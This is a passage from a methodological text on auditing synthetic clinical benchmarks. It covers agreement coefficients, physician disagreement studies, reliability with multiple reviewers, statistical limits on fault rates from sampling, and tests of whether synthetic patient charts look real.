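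Kappa and the other chance-corrected coefficients subtract the agreement that random verdicts would produce, using the same basic formula:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coefficients differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is for two reviewers, assumes that each would keep passing the same share of records when guessing. If those shares are p₁ and p₂, chance agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Both reviewers in the example pass 95%:

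chance agreement = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

kappa = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05

Fleiss' kappa works for any fixed number of reviewers. To calculate chance agreement, it pools all their verdicts and adds up the squares of each answer's share. In the example it also gives −0.05.

Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of records that the reviewers pass:

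chance agreement = 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095

AC1 = (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.89

If the form offers more than two answers, AC1 multiplies each answer's share by one minus that share, adds the results, and divides the sum by the number of answers minus one.

When two reviewers pass the same share of records, the chance terms of kappa and AC1 always add up to 1, as 0.905 and 0.095 do. The two coefficients are therefore equal if the reviewers pass half of the records, and they differ more as the pass rate approaches 100%. According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, Gwet objects that kappa's chance term can reach 1 when it should never exceed 0.5. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, treat a low kappa alongside high agreement as a paradox and also favour AC1.

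In an audit, though, the low kappa is a useful sign that the reviewers may have missed faults, which the team would not suspect from an AC1 of 0.89. The two reviewers raised five objections each and never objected to the same record. If all ten objections were right, each reviewer missed the five faults that the other found, so there are probably more that neither found.

Kappa's weakness is that a few records can change it a great deal. If both reviewers had failed the same two records and each had failed four others alone, kappa would be 0.29 instead of −0.05, while AC1 would rise only from 0.89 to 0.91. Authors can avoid choosing between the two statistics by publishing the four counts in the table, so that readers can calculate either.

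None of these measures counts errors that both reviewers missed. Percent agreement, kappa and AC1 are the same whether 20 of the 90 records that both reviewers passed contain a fault or none do.

Verbal labels for the coefficients add another difficulty. Many authors follow Landis and Koch, who called a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they acknowledged these limits were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the labels for AC1, because its values aren't comparable with kappa's. In the study of personality disorder diagnoses that reports Gwet's objection, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same verdicts, so their agreement would be "moderate" by kappa and "substantial"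 by AC1.

### An audit with an AC1 of 0.927

Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ObGynLongBench*, report a high AC1 for a benchmark of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about pregnancy care. The patient records are real, but language models drafted the questions from clinical rules they had extracted from textbooks and guidelines. Three obstetrics and gynaecology residents who had not helped build the benchmark independently reviewed the same 100 randomly chosen cases. They saw the question, the options, the reference answer and the patient's record up to the decision, then marked the reference answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

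| | Correct | Incorrect | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First resident | 95 | 2 | 3 |
| Second resident | 93 | 2 | 5 |
| Third resident | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority verdict | 96 | 1 | 3 |

All three residents agreed on 90 cases, and AC1 was 0.927. Xiang and colleagues say they chose AC1 because almost all the verdicts were the same, which can distort kappa. Fleiss' kappa, calculated here from their published counts, is about 0.22, which is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale. Average agreement between pairs of residents was 93%, and chance agreement by Fleiss' method is 91%.

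The counts fit only one distribution of objections. All three residents accepted 90 reference answers, only one resident objected to or doubted each of another six, two did so for each of the other four, and all three never did so for the same case. The AC1 of 0.927 therefore mostly reflects the 90 cases that nobody questioned. The residents saw the reference answers from the start, so some of that agreement may come from anchoring.

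### Why physicians disagree

A low coefficient doesn't show whether some reviewers are stricter than others, a question is unclear, or particular cases are hard to judge. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, tried to separate these causes using 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. For each judgment, a physician read a model's response to a health conversation and decided whether it met one of 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, each of which paired one response with one criterion.

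Borgohain and Mariathas coded each verdict as 1 if the physician said the response met the criterion and 0 otherwise. They then fitted a model that treats a verdict as the sum of four parts:

verdict = overall average + physician's leniency + effect of the criterion + remainder

Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

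The 81.8% remainder includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences in quality that they agreed about, because the model has no term for the individual case. Two verdicts on the same case differed about 22% of the time, which implies a variance of about 0.11 within cases. The remainder's total variance is 0.148, so roughly a quarter of it must be consistent differences between cases. The rest comes from physicians who reacted differently to a particular case or might have answered differently on another day. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't separate those two causes.

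Borgohain and Mariathas analysed disagreement directly and found that the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of its variance. Medical specialty also explained little, since none of the 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties showed a reliable difference. A model that used features of the text such as length and wording was only slightly better than guessing at predicting which cases the physicians would dispute, and one that used numerical representations of the text's meaning was no better than guessing.

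Missing information had a clearer effect. A separate group of physicians had already labelled the kind of uncertainty in the conversation for 8,526 of the cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases disputed | Odds of a dispute, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 (95% interval 0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

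Missing context or unclear wording more than doubled the odds of a dispute, while real medical ambiguity had no detectable effect. This is encouraging for audits of synthetic records, because their authors can add a missing fact, such as the blood urea in the pneumonia case, to an invented patient's record.

Such repairs may not reduce disagreement much. The uncertainty labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it had some other source. The comparison also didn't test whether physicians would judge the same cases differently once the missing facts were added.

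The result for medical ambiguity may not carry over to reference answers. In HealthBench, physicians judged whether a response properly acknowledged an uncertain diagnosis, and they can agree on that while disagreeing about what the diagnosis is. Physicians auditing a diagnostic benchmark have to judge the diagnosis itself.

### Ten physicians on the same answers

Most HealthBench cases had only two judges, so a dispute was usually a tie. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) used ten physicians in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. Five language models answered the same fill-in-the-blank questions, taken from flashcards that German medical students use for revision. For 200 of the questions, all ten physicians judged the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. They worked without discussing the answers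 or practising together first.

Averaged over all 45 pairs of physicians, agreement was 84.1% and kappa was 0.61. The physicians agreed more often about Gemma 3 4B's answers than about Gemma 3 27B's (89.1% against 82.9%), but kappa was lower for the smaller model (0.62 against 0.66). Most of the smaller model's answers were wrong, so more agreement was expected by chance, and kappa corrects for this.

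These figures leave out every pair in which a physician abstained. Physicians abstained more often on harder questions, with the median rate rising from 2.7% for the easiest group to 13.7% for the hardest. The published agreement therefore covers only answers that physicians felt able to judge. An audit that lets reviewers answer "cannot judge" should report how often they did so, alongside any agreement coefficient that excludes those answers.

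Philipp and colleagues also compared each physician with the majority verdict of the other nine. Agreement rose to 88.3% and kappa to 0.71, because taking the majority removes the effect of some individual physicians' odd verdicts.

### How reliability grows with more reviewers

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects consistent differences between cases rather than differences between reviewers or chance. It can be low when doctors judge a whole chart. For example, Hayward and Hofer (2001) had physicians review 111 deaths in seven American veterans' hospitals and rate whether better care would have prevented them. According to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*, in almost every case where one physician blamed an error for the death, most of the other reviewers did not.

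Lucian Leape said the study's sample was too small. He had helped write the report whose much higher estimate of deaths the study challenged. APSF (2001), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, pointed out that the 6% of deaths judged probably preventable came to only seven patients, and that the researchers hadn't randomly chosen which charts would get several reviews.

A later analysis suggests that those flaws were not the only cause of the low reliability. In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016) re-analysed the 383 American reviews together with 653 reviews of 191 deaths in Britain, where the researchers had assigned charts to reviewers at random. The reliability of a single review was 0.23 in the American data and 0.27 in the British, so about three quarters of the variation between ratings came from the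 reviewers or from chance.

Averaging several independent ratings reduces this noise. With k reviewers, the noise in the average is 1/k of the noise in one rating, while the real differences between cases stay the same. This gives the Spearman-Brown formula, in which r is the reliability of one review:

reliability of the average of k reviews = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

| Reliability of one review | 2 reviewers | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 12 reviewers |
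|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The top row is close to the reliability found in the studies of hospital deaths, from which Manaseki-Holland and colleagues conclude that a sound decision about a single death would take 12 reviews. The HealthBench figures imply a reliability of about 0.4 for one verdict. The German physicians' kappa of 0.61 is also a rough guide to reliability, and it places them in the bottom row, where three reviewers are enough to reach 0.8.

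Judging whether a death was preventable is unusually hard because the reviewer has to imagine what would have happened with better care. It is much easier to check whether a rationale cites a test that isn't in the record. A team could therefore estimate reliability for each question in a small pilot and assign more reviewers only to those with low reliability.

The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. If every reviewer learned the same outdated guideline, their average will be very reliable and still wrong. Even perfect reliability would mean only that the average matched the average from a very large group of similar reviewers.

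Unreliable reviewers also distort the estimated number of faults. When Manaseki-Holland and colleagues adjusted the British and American data for inconsistency between reviews, the share of deaths counted as probably or definitely preventable fell below 1%. Forster, O'Rourke and Shojania (2007) similarly found in *Combining ratings from multiple physician reviewers helped to overcome the uncertainty* that relying on one reviewer tended to overestimate medical errors. When errors are rare, even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms.

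### Rules for combining verdicts

A benchmark needs one decision per case, so the team also has to choose a rule for combining verdicts. In the *ObGynLongBench* audit, a team that rejected a case whenever any resident failed to mark the answer correct would have rejected ten of the 100 cases. A majority rule would have rejected four, and a rule that required all three residents to object would have rejected none. ("Unanimity" is an ambiguous name for a rule, because it can mean that all reviewers must pass a case or that all must reject it.)

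The 1,000-case example shows the drawbacks of each rule. The table assumes that each reviewer catches 60% of the 100 faulty cases and wrongly flags 5% of the 900 sound ones, and that reviewers' mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Faulty cases kept | Sound cases lost | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40 | 45 | 4.5% |
| Two reviewers, any objection rejects | 16 | 88 | 1.9% |
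| Two reviewers, both must object | 64 | 2 | 6.7% |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 35 | 7 | 3.8% |
| Two reviewers, a third settles disagreements | 35 | 7 | 3.8% |
| Three reviewers, any objection rejects | 6 | 128 | 0.8% |

If one objection is enough to reject a case, two reviewers miss 16 of the 100 faulty cases, because each misses 40% and 40% of 40% is 16%. They also reject 88 sound cases. For a synthetic benchmark, it is usually worth rejecting them to remove more faulty ones, because generated cases are easy to replace, though the replacements also need an audit.

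A majority vote of three reviewers removes far fewer sound cases, but it catches only 65 of the 100 faulty ones, compared with 60 for one reviewer working alone. If each reviewer caught 40% of faults instead of 60%, the majority would catch only 35%. Majority voting therefore suits questions that most reviewers usually get right, but works badly for faults that most of them overlook.

Using a third reviewer only for disagreements gives the same result as having all three read everything. In this example it takes about 134 extra reviews instead of 1,000.

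If the two reviewers miss exactly the same faulty cases, 40 are accepted instead of 16. The second reviewer then removes no further faults and may still reject sound cases. Real reviewers probably fall between these extremes, since some faults are harder to spot than others. In the test by Shawon and colleagues, about 10% of the altered facts were accepted by both annotators, compared with about 4% expected if their misses had been independent.

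A team that seeds errors can measure this overlap by counting how many both reviewers miss. If both miss 28 out of 100, about 28 of the 100 faulty cases would remain. Latent class analysis is a statistical alternative to the majority vote. It uses the pattern of verdicts to estimate how likely each case is to be faulty and how often reviewers err. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017) applied it to reviews of hospital deaths. The standard form of the analysis also assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, so it can't reveal a fault that every reviewer overlooks.

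### Third reviewers and discussion

Beyond the 200 shared questions, Philipp and colleagues assigned two physicians to each of 3,600 questions, which had 18,000 answers in total. The pairs' verdicts left 2,770 of these answers unsettled. The tenth physician then served as third reviewer, judging the affected questions independently, and settled 2,537 of the 2,770 answers (91.6%).

That percentage is weak evidence that the verdicts were right, because when two physicians are split between correct and incorrect, any third vote other than an abstention creates a majority. The same physician also settled all of these answers, so one person's standards decided about 14% of the labels. Rotating the role among several reviewers would reduce the dependence on one person, and asking the third reviewer for a written reason would let others check each decision.

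Discussion can bring two reviewers closer to each other without bringing them much closer to their colleagues. In one experiment, 13 physicians reviewed 95 hospital records, then discussed their differences in pairs and rated the records again. On whether medical care had caused the patient's abnormal laboratory result, reliability rose from 0.46 to 0.71 within pairs, but only from 0.36 to 0.40 between physicians from different pairs. A different pair could therefore easily have reached a different consensus. *LiveClin*'s repeated rounds between an annotator and an inspector carry the same risk.

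Discussion is still useful when a reviewer has overlooked something. If one reviewer of the pneumonia case points to the penicillin allergy, the other can confirm it in the record and change the verdict. A team could allow reviewers to change a verdict only if they cite a passage in the record or the guideline. The team should calculate any agreement coefficient from the verdicts given before discussion, because a coefficient calculated afterwards mainly measures how well the reviewers persuaded one another.

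### Keeping or deleting disputed cases

Some disputes remain after a third review or a discussion. Philipp and colleagues left 374 of their 19,000 answers (2.0%) without a consensus and excluded them from the analyses that needed one. Excluding so few answers can't have changed the models' scores much. Deleting every case that two reviewers first disagreed about would have a much larger effect.

Suppose reviewers dispute 15% of a benchmark's cases, and a model gets 90% of the undisputed cases right but only 50% of the disputed ones. Deleting the disputed cases raises its score from 84% to 90%. The higher score is fairer if those cases had bad reference answers, but if they were sound but difficult, deleting them has made the benchmark easier.

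Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping the full distribution of physicians' verdicts, so that a benchmark can distinguish a model that is wrong from one whose answer matches a minority of physicians. This requires more reviewers than most audits have. In their own data, 94.1% of cases had exactly two judges, and a one-to-one split doesn't show whether physicians in general are evenly divided or one of the two made a mistake.

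Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, deliberately kept disputed cases. A language model wrote dilemmas in which a doctor must choose between two reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or letting the patient leave. One physician could approve, edit or reject each case, and a second approved or rejected it without knowing the first's verdict. The reviewers rejected 60 of the 110 candidates. When 25 physicians then chose an option in each of the remaining 50 cases, their agreement was low (Fleiss' kappa = 0.24), and in 24 cases neither option won more than 70% of the votes.

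This benchmark measures which values a model favours, so the low kappa isn't a fault. The reviewers had to agree that a case was realistic and that both options were defensible, but not on which option to choose. Audits of diagnostic benchmarks can also ask separately whether a case is sound and which answers deserve credit.

How to handle a disputed case then depends on why the reviewers disagree. If the record lacks a fact, the authors can add it and send the case back for review. If two diagnoses fit the findings equally well, they can accept both, which is better when a doctor would face the same uncertainty in practice. They can also add a finding that rules one out, which is better when the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can tell the two diseases apart.

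Each accepted answer needs a reason that the other reviewers recognise as medically sound, even if they would have chosen differently. The benchmark shouldn't give amoxicillin a third of the credit for the patient with the penicillin allergy just because one of three reviewers approved it. When the reviewers can't agree on whether the reason for an answer is sound, a small team should delete the case and report how many cases it deleted because of such disagreements.

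## How many records to review, and what a clean sample shows

Clinicians can use these rules to settle the records they have read. Most audits cover only a sample, so the team also has to estimate how many faults remain in the records nobody read. Even if one record in 11 were faulty, a random sample of 30 would contain no faulty records about 6% of the time, so a clean sample doesn't show that all the unread records are sound.

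### A sample with no faults

If a share p of a benchmark's cases is faulty, a case drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p, and n such cases are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the fault rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Records reviewed, all sound | 95% upper limit on the fault rate | Faulty records this allows in 10,000 |
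|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |

Surgeons face the same problem with a complication they haven't yet seen. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend approximating the 95% limit as 3/n when there are more than 30 patients. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out that the full formula also works for other confidence levels. With 0.01 in place of 0.05, 100 sound records give a 99% limit of 4.5%.

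The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the benchmark. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends an exact calculation instead, particularly when the sample is more than about a tenth of the benchmark. If a team reviews 100 of 200 cases and finds nothing wrong, the exact limit is four faulty cases, all among the 100 not reviewed. That is 2% of the benchmark, compared with the formula's 3%.

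### A sample with some faults

When reviewers find faults, the team also needs a lower limit on the fault rate. The exact method, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, gives both limits. If the true fault rate were at the lower limit, a sample of the same size would have a 2.5% chance of containing at least as many faults as the reviewers found, and if it were at the upper limit, a 2.5% chance of containing that many or fewer. Three faults in 100 cases give an interval from 0.6% to 8.5%, while 15 in 500, also 3%, give 1.7% to 4.9%.

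Klie and colleagues warn against the simpler interval in many textbooks, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), because it works badly when faults are rare. If a sample of 30 records has no faults, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the other 9,970 records could still contain some.

Precise estimates are expensive. Klie and colleagues calculate that a team must check 501 items from a dataset of 24,799 to measure an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points. At 15 minutes a case and $24 an hour, one reviewer would cost about $3,000. Few teams do anything similar, even for ordinary datasets. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that only 18% of publications with human-labelled data reported an error rate. Most of those rates came from a subset of the data, and nearly all had very wide intervals.

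Medical researchers who look for errors in real charts plan their samples in advance. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* quotes a Swedish study in which researchers expected preventable harm in about 5% of hospital admissions and chose 2,000 admissions to measure the rate to within one percentage point. They also drew extra records because they expected about 10% to be missing or incomplete.

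A team that only needs to know whether a benchmark is good enough can use acceptance sampling, a method from factory inspection. The team sets a sample size and a maximum number of faults, then accepts or rejects the whole batch. For example, it could review 59 cases and accept the batch only if all are sound. A batch with 5% faulty cases would then pass less than 5% of the time, but a good batch with 1% faulty cases would fail 45% of the time. Reviewing 93 cases and allowing one fault also has less than a 5% chance of passing the bad batch, but rejects the good one only 24% of the time. Klie and colleagues found that acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer reviews than estimating the error rate, especially if reviewers stop as soon as the result is clear.

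### When the true limit is higher

The formula assumes the team draws cases one at a time from the whole benchmark. With a benchmark built from 200 templates, with 50 cases each, a team might for convenience pick ten templates at random and read ten cases from each. If a bad template spoils every case made from it, these 100 reviews test only ten templates, and the limit is 26% instead of 3%. Ten conversations with one simulated patient cause the same problem, because a mistake in the hidden record can turn up in all ten. Drawing 100 cases at random from all 10,000 restores the 3% limit.

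Cases from one group usually resemble each other only partly. The coefficient ρ measures that resemblance, from 0 (none) to 1 (a group's cases are all sound or all faulty). If the team reads m cases per group, n reviews give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten cases per group and ρ = 0.1, 100 reviews are equivalent to about 53 independent ones.

A random sample can also miss rare diseases. If a disease accounts for ten of a benchmark's 1,000 cases, a sample of 100 leaves it out about 35% of the time. The 3% limit still holds for the whole benchmark, but it allows 30 faulty cases, which could include all ten for that disease. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, so a team can calculate a separate limit for each disease. These limits are much weaker. If a team reviews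 ten cases of a disease and finds them all sound, the limit is 26%, and if it reviews only one and finds it sound, the limit is 95%.

The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every fault. As *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises for drug trials, a report of zero events means little unless readers know how thoroughly the researchers looked. If reviewers detect 60% of faults, the team must divide the limit by 0.6, raising it from 9.5% to 15.8% for 30 records and from 3.0% to 4.9% for 100. The acceptance plan that allows no faults would then need 99 cases instead of 59.

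### Thirty SimSUM notes

Rabaey and colleagues had five general practitioners rate 30 notes drawn at random from the 10,000 in *SimSUM*. The researchers first worked through three practice notes with each doctor, who then rated the 30 alone, in a different order from the others, taking five to ten minutes a note. All five doctors read the same notes, so their 150 reviews covered only 30 different notes. The limit depends on the number of different notes, so it can't be lower than 9.5%. If each doctor had read 30 different notes, a clean result would have lowered the limit to 2.0%.

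Rabaey and colleagues chose the overlap to get a range of opinions on each note and to measure agreement. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected coefficient) of 0.21 for clinical accuracy, so a single doctor's verdict on each of 150 notes would have been hard to trust. Two doctors per note would have been a reasonable compromise. The same 150 reviews would have covered 75 notes and, if all were sound, put an upper limit of 3.9% on the rate of faulty notes.

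The sample wasn't entirely clean. The average of 4.92 for clinical accuracy means the doctors took off a total of 12 points across 150 ratings. As with the liver cancer records, the published scores don't show how many notes lost those points, so readers can't calculate an interval.

The sample also seems to have missed one type of note. Twenty of the 30 notes came from the standard prompt and ten from a prompt for patients with neither respiratory symptoms nor underlying conditions such as asthma. A third prompt, for patients with an underlying condition but no symptoms, produced 239 notes, but none appear in the description of the sample. A random sample of 30 would miss a group that small about half the time.

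Some prompts produced faults more often than others. The doctors assigned a penalty whenever a note departed from its instructions. They gave 41 penalties in 100 reviews of notes from the standard prompt and five in 50 reviews of notes from the other prompts.

### Sampling by group and by risk

Stratified sampling prevents such gaps. The team divides the benchmark into groups, for example by disease, template or prompt, and draws a set number of cases at random from each. If small groups get more than their share of the sample, the team has to weight the results by the size of each group:

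overall fault rate = sum over all groups of (group's share of the benchmark × fault rate in its sample)

Weighting can change the result a great deal. In *Language Models as Semantic Teachers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote more than 100,000 short clinical reports from the metadata of heart, lung and cough recordings, such as the patient's details and whether the lungs crackled or wheezed. The researchers used the reports to train a model, not to test one. One pulmonologist compared 50 reports with their metadata, ten from each of five datasets. None contradicted the metadata and all were clinically plausible, but six (12%) contained unsupported detail. One mentioned "no abnormalities in respiratory function", which normal breath sounds at one spot can't establish.

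The reports came from seven datasets of very different sizes, and the paper's account of the review doesn't list the five that were sampled. One dataset, of coughs and breaths recorded in the UK during the COVID-19 pandemic, supplied 69% of all reports. If it was among the five, it supplied only 20% of the sample. In that case, the rate of unsupported detail, weighted by dataset size, could be over 40% if all six faulty reports came from that dataset, or under 1% if they all came from the smallest one. Publishing the number of faulty reports from each dataset would remove this uncertainty.

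The result on contradictions is also weaker than 50 out of 50 suggests. With only ten reports reviewed per dataset and no contradictions found, the upper limit on the contradiction rate is still 26% for each dataset, and two other datasets were not reviewed. The pulmonologist checked the reports against metadata, so a report on a mislabelled recording would have passed if it matched the wrong label.

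Sampling by risk means reading the most suspicious cases first, such as those flagged by an automatic check. This finds more faults per hour, but the fault rate in such a sample isn't the rate in the whole benchmark. If a check flags 100 of 1,000 cases, and 40 of those are faulty along with 2% of the other 900, the overall rate is 5.8%, not 40%. The physicians' review of MedCalc-Bench started with the cases where automatic answers disagreed most with the reference, so its fault rate isn't the rate for the whole benchmark either.

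An estimated fault rate can also be too low. In *SimSUM*, GPT-4o checked all 10,000 notes against their instructions and flagged 52 as inconsistent. The authors confirmed these by hand and had the model rewrite them. This suggests a fault rate of about 0.5%, but the five doctors gave 46 penalties for inconsistency across just 30 notes. Some of those penalties must concern the same fault, but the automatic check clearly missed many faults that the doctors noticed.

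If a team reads every suspicious case and a random sample of the rest, it can repair the suspicious cases and still estimate the overall rate by weighting the two results.

### Validating the generator instead of the cases

Some teams review one batch of output carefully, then let the generator produce more cases without further review. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with BRIE, a benchmark for finding information in long patient charts. The charts are real, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and reference answers. It first reduced each patient's notes to a list of dated facts, then used the list and the latest admission note to write questions a doctor might ask when admitting the patient.

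Fifteen physicians reviewed the questions with access to the full chart. Two physicians reviewed each question, its answer and the supporting facts on 14 criteria. Of the 675 questions with complete reviews, they judged 83.7% clinically relevant and 73.3% naturally phrased. They judged 92.0% of the answers consistent with the chart and 89.8% complete.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Generated | 750 |
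| Complete reviews from two physicians | 675 |
| Question consistent with the chart | 660 |
| Question clinically relevant | 550 |
| At least one physician found no fault in the answer | 508 |
| Both physicians found no fault in the answer | 308 |

The published benchmark has 508 items. In 200 of them (39%), one physician but not the other found something missing, irrelevant or invented in the reference answer. A third physician settled disagreements about relevance but not about answers. Cahoon and colleagues reviewed 50 of the disputed answers and concluded that the physicians mostly differed over how much detail to include. They may well be right, since 116 of the disputes were about completeness and only 41 about consistency with the chart. But BRIE scores models on the share of the reference answer's facts they recall, so a missing or superfluous fact affects the score even if it wouldn't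 affect care.

The 89.8% figure can't be the share of answers that both physicians found complete, because they disagreed on 116 of 675, which leaves at most 82.8%.

Four other physicians later checked alternative readings of 100 BRIE questions and found that 87 of the questions had at least one more valid reading with its own answer. Scoring each model against the valid answer that best matched its response raised the average share of facts recalled by 12 percentage points, so some good responses had been marked down when there was only one reference answer per question.

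Cahoon and colleagues then generated 1,000 new questions, without clinician review, from the charts of 100 patients admitted in 2026. They argue that the new set is equivalent to BRIE because a model, Qwen 3.5 27B, recalled 70% of the reference facts in it, compared with 73% in BRIE. But the same model scored 73% on all 675 original questions, including the 167, about a quarter, that the review had removed. Removing those questions made no difference to the score, so a similar score on the new set can't show that its questions are sound.

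The physicians' review gives a better forecast. If the generator works as well on the new charts as on the old ones, about 250 of the 1,000 new questions would fail the filter that produced BRIE, and about 540 would fail if both physicians had to accept the answer. The review validated a process in which two physicians screened the generator's questions, but no physicians screened the new set.

Even that forecast is less certain than the published intervals suggest. The interval for clinical relevance, 80.9% to 86.3%, is calculated as if the 675 questions were independent, but they come from only 68 patients. If questions about the same patient had a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the interval would widen to roughly 80% to 87%.

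In *Fully Open Meditron*, Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) had clinicians review even less of the output. The team built a collection of medical questions and answers for training language models, about 64% of it synthetic. Four physicians checked the prompts and three sample outputs from each prompt template, and discussed any disagreements.

The review led to four changes. The prompts now protect treatments that look outdated in rich countries but are standard where resources are scarce, and they call for a place and a course of illness in each case. They allow misleading details in the question but not in the answer, and they exclude weak sources and wording that assumes an American setting.

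A sample of three outputs has an 88% chance of containing a fault that affects half of a template's outputs, but only a 14% chance of containing one that affects 5% of them. Even if all three are sound, the 95% upper confidence limit on the fault rate is 63%. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that their audit limits "systematic but not item-level errors". They don't describe any review of outputs from the revised prompts, so the physicians may have approved samples from a pipeline that the team then changed.

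### What has to stay the same

A validation applies to new cases only if they are produced in the same way as the reviewed ones. The model has to be the same version, and checking its name isn't enough, because a provider can update a model without renaming it. Rabaey and colleagues state that they used the May 2024 release of GPT-4o and give the setting that controls how varied its output is. The prompts and any automatic checks that discard or rewrite cases also have to stay the same. Even a small correction to a prompt can introduce a new fault while removing an old one.

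The source population is harder to hold constant. Of the new BRIE questions, 64% concern patients' other illnesses and 17% depend on facts deep in the chart, compared with 55% and 13% of the 675 original questions. If the generator makes more mistakes on such questions, its overall fault rate will rise even though the software hasn't changed. All the charts come from one hospital system, and Cahoon and colleagues say other institutions would need their own evaluation.

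Changes to medical guidelines matter most when the reference answer is a treatment. BRIE's answers describe what a chart contains, so a new guideline hardly affects them. Fully Open Meditron draws many of its answers from 46,469 clinical guidelines. If one of those guidelines changes, an answer that was right when a physician approved the prompt can become wrong, and rerunning the same generator would then reproduce the old answer.

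After any of these changes, the team needs a random sample from the new output. The 93-case acceptance plan would take one reviewer about 23 hours at 15 minutes a case and cost about $560 at $24 an hour.

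## Why a record that looks real may still be wrong

New samples help only if reviewers look for faults in them. Some teams instead ask clinicians whether each record is real or synthetic. The researchers mix real and generated records, hide where each came from, and count the correct answers. If clinicians are right only about half the time, as they would be by guessing, the researchers conclude that the generated records look real.

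This test measures realism and can't show whether a record is correct. A clinician may recognise a sound record as synthetic because its sentences are too polished, or take a dangerous one for real because doctors make such mistakes too. The pneumonia case could easily pass, since doctors do sometimes prescribe penicillins to patients with a recorded allergy and the amoxicillin is therefore no reason to guess "synthetic".

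### Ten physicians, ten charts

Park and colleagues used this test on *Synthetic Hospital*. They built its 1,268 invented patients from 5,602 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A program grouped questions with compatible ages and shared diagnoses, and a language model, Kimi 2.5, combined each group into one patient's history. The researchers then matched five of these patients with five real ones from MIMIC-IV by clinical field, sex, age and chart length.

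Physicians could have told the two kinds of chart apart by layout alone, so the researchers converted the real charts with a rule-based program. It sorted each note into the same 18 types of section, moved the dates into 2020 to 2024 while keeping the gaps between visits, and replaced blanked-out doctors' names with invented ones. It also wrote out abbreviated blood tests in full and cut radiology reports down to their conclusions. It didn't change the wording of the notes, so physicians could still see phrases like "No CP or SOB" (no chest pain or shortness of breath).

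A final step removed sections that only one kind of chart could contain. It took the social history out of the synthetic charts, because MIMIC-IV redacts that section, and took the demographic section and the doctor's assessment and plan out of the real ones.

Ten licensed physicians each read all ten charts, in different random orders. They correctly judged whether a chart was real or synthetic in 53 of 100 judgments (95% interval, 43% to 63%). They did about equally well on real charts (52%) and synthetic ones (54%), and they agreed no more than expected by chance (Fleiss' kappa = −0.05). One physician got nine out of ten right, but if ten people guess, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will do that well.

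### Why 53% doesn't prove that the charts are indistinguishable

The result fits pure guessing, but it also fits a modest ability to tell the charts apart. Suppose physicians recognise some charts with certainty and toss a coin for the rest:

accuracy = share recognised + (1 − share recognised) / 2

At the upper limit of 63% accuracy, physicians would be recognising 26% of the charts and guessing on the rest. A test of this size would also often miss a real ability. If physicians answered correctly 60% of the time, more than half of tests with 100 independent judgments would not produce a significant result.

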